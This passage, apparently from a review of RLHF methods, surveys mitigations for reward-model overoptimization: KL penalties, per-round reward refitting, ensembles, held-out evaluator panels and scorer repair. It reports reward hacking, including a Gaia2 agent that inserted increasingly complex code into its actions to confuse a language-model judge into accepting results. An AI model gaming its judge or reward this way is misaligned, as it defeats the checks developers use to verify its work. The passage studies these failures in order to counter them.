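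A *KL limit* is the most common precaution. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence, so it worked much like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. The penalty looked far more useful in the protein-sequence experiments, but those compared finished models rather than models at equal divergence, so stopping earlier might have achieved part of the gain.

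*Fresh comparisons* address the cause more directly. A developer can divide training into $k$ rounds and, in each round, fit a new reward model to the current policy's answers. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances from each round add up, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that the final gold score will increase by $\beta d \log k$, or $1.39\,\beta d$ for four rounds. They did not test this prediction.

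An *ensemble* is a set of reward models whose scores are combined, for example by taking the lowest. If three models give an odd answer 4.0, 3.8 and 0.5, the policy receives 0.5, so training does little to encourage similar answers. This fails when the models share an error, such as scoring long answers too highly because they learned from the same data. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies in which ensembles reduced overoptimization, by Coste and colleagues (2024) and Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), though the second found that ensembles do not eliminate reward hacking. Razin and colleagues suggest that ensembles also help because several models are less likely to all give the policy's answers nearly equal scores.

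A *held-out evaluator*, which plays no part in training, can show when to stop. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a panel of separate models as the held-out evaluator for medical and scientific answers. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 76 to 82 percent of judgments. When it supplied the training reward, that reward rose sharply, while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92 percent of judgments. Training on its scores reduced exploitation of the training reward, but the panel still rejected some of the newly rewarded answers throughout training.

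Developers can also repair the scorer once they see how a policy exploits it. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent that learned to put strings of increasingly complex code into its actions, which confused the language model judge into accepting the result. Adding a style check stopped this.

Repairing tests can introduce new errors. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found that 61.9 percent of the tests that language models wrote to block wrong solutions also rejected the correct one. Running each new test on a known correct solution catches this mistake, but it doesn't catch tests that reject only other correct solutions. Tests that rejected correct solutions were the most common flaw in SWE-bench Verified.
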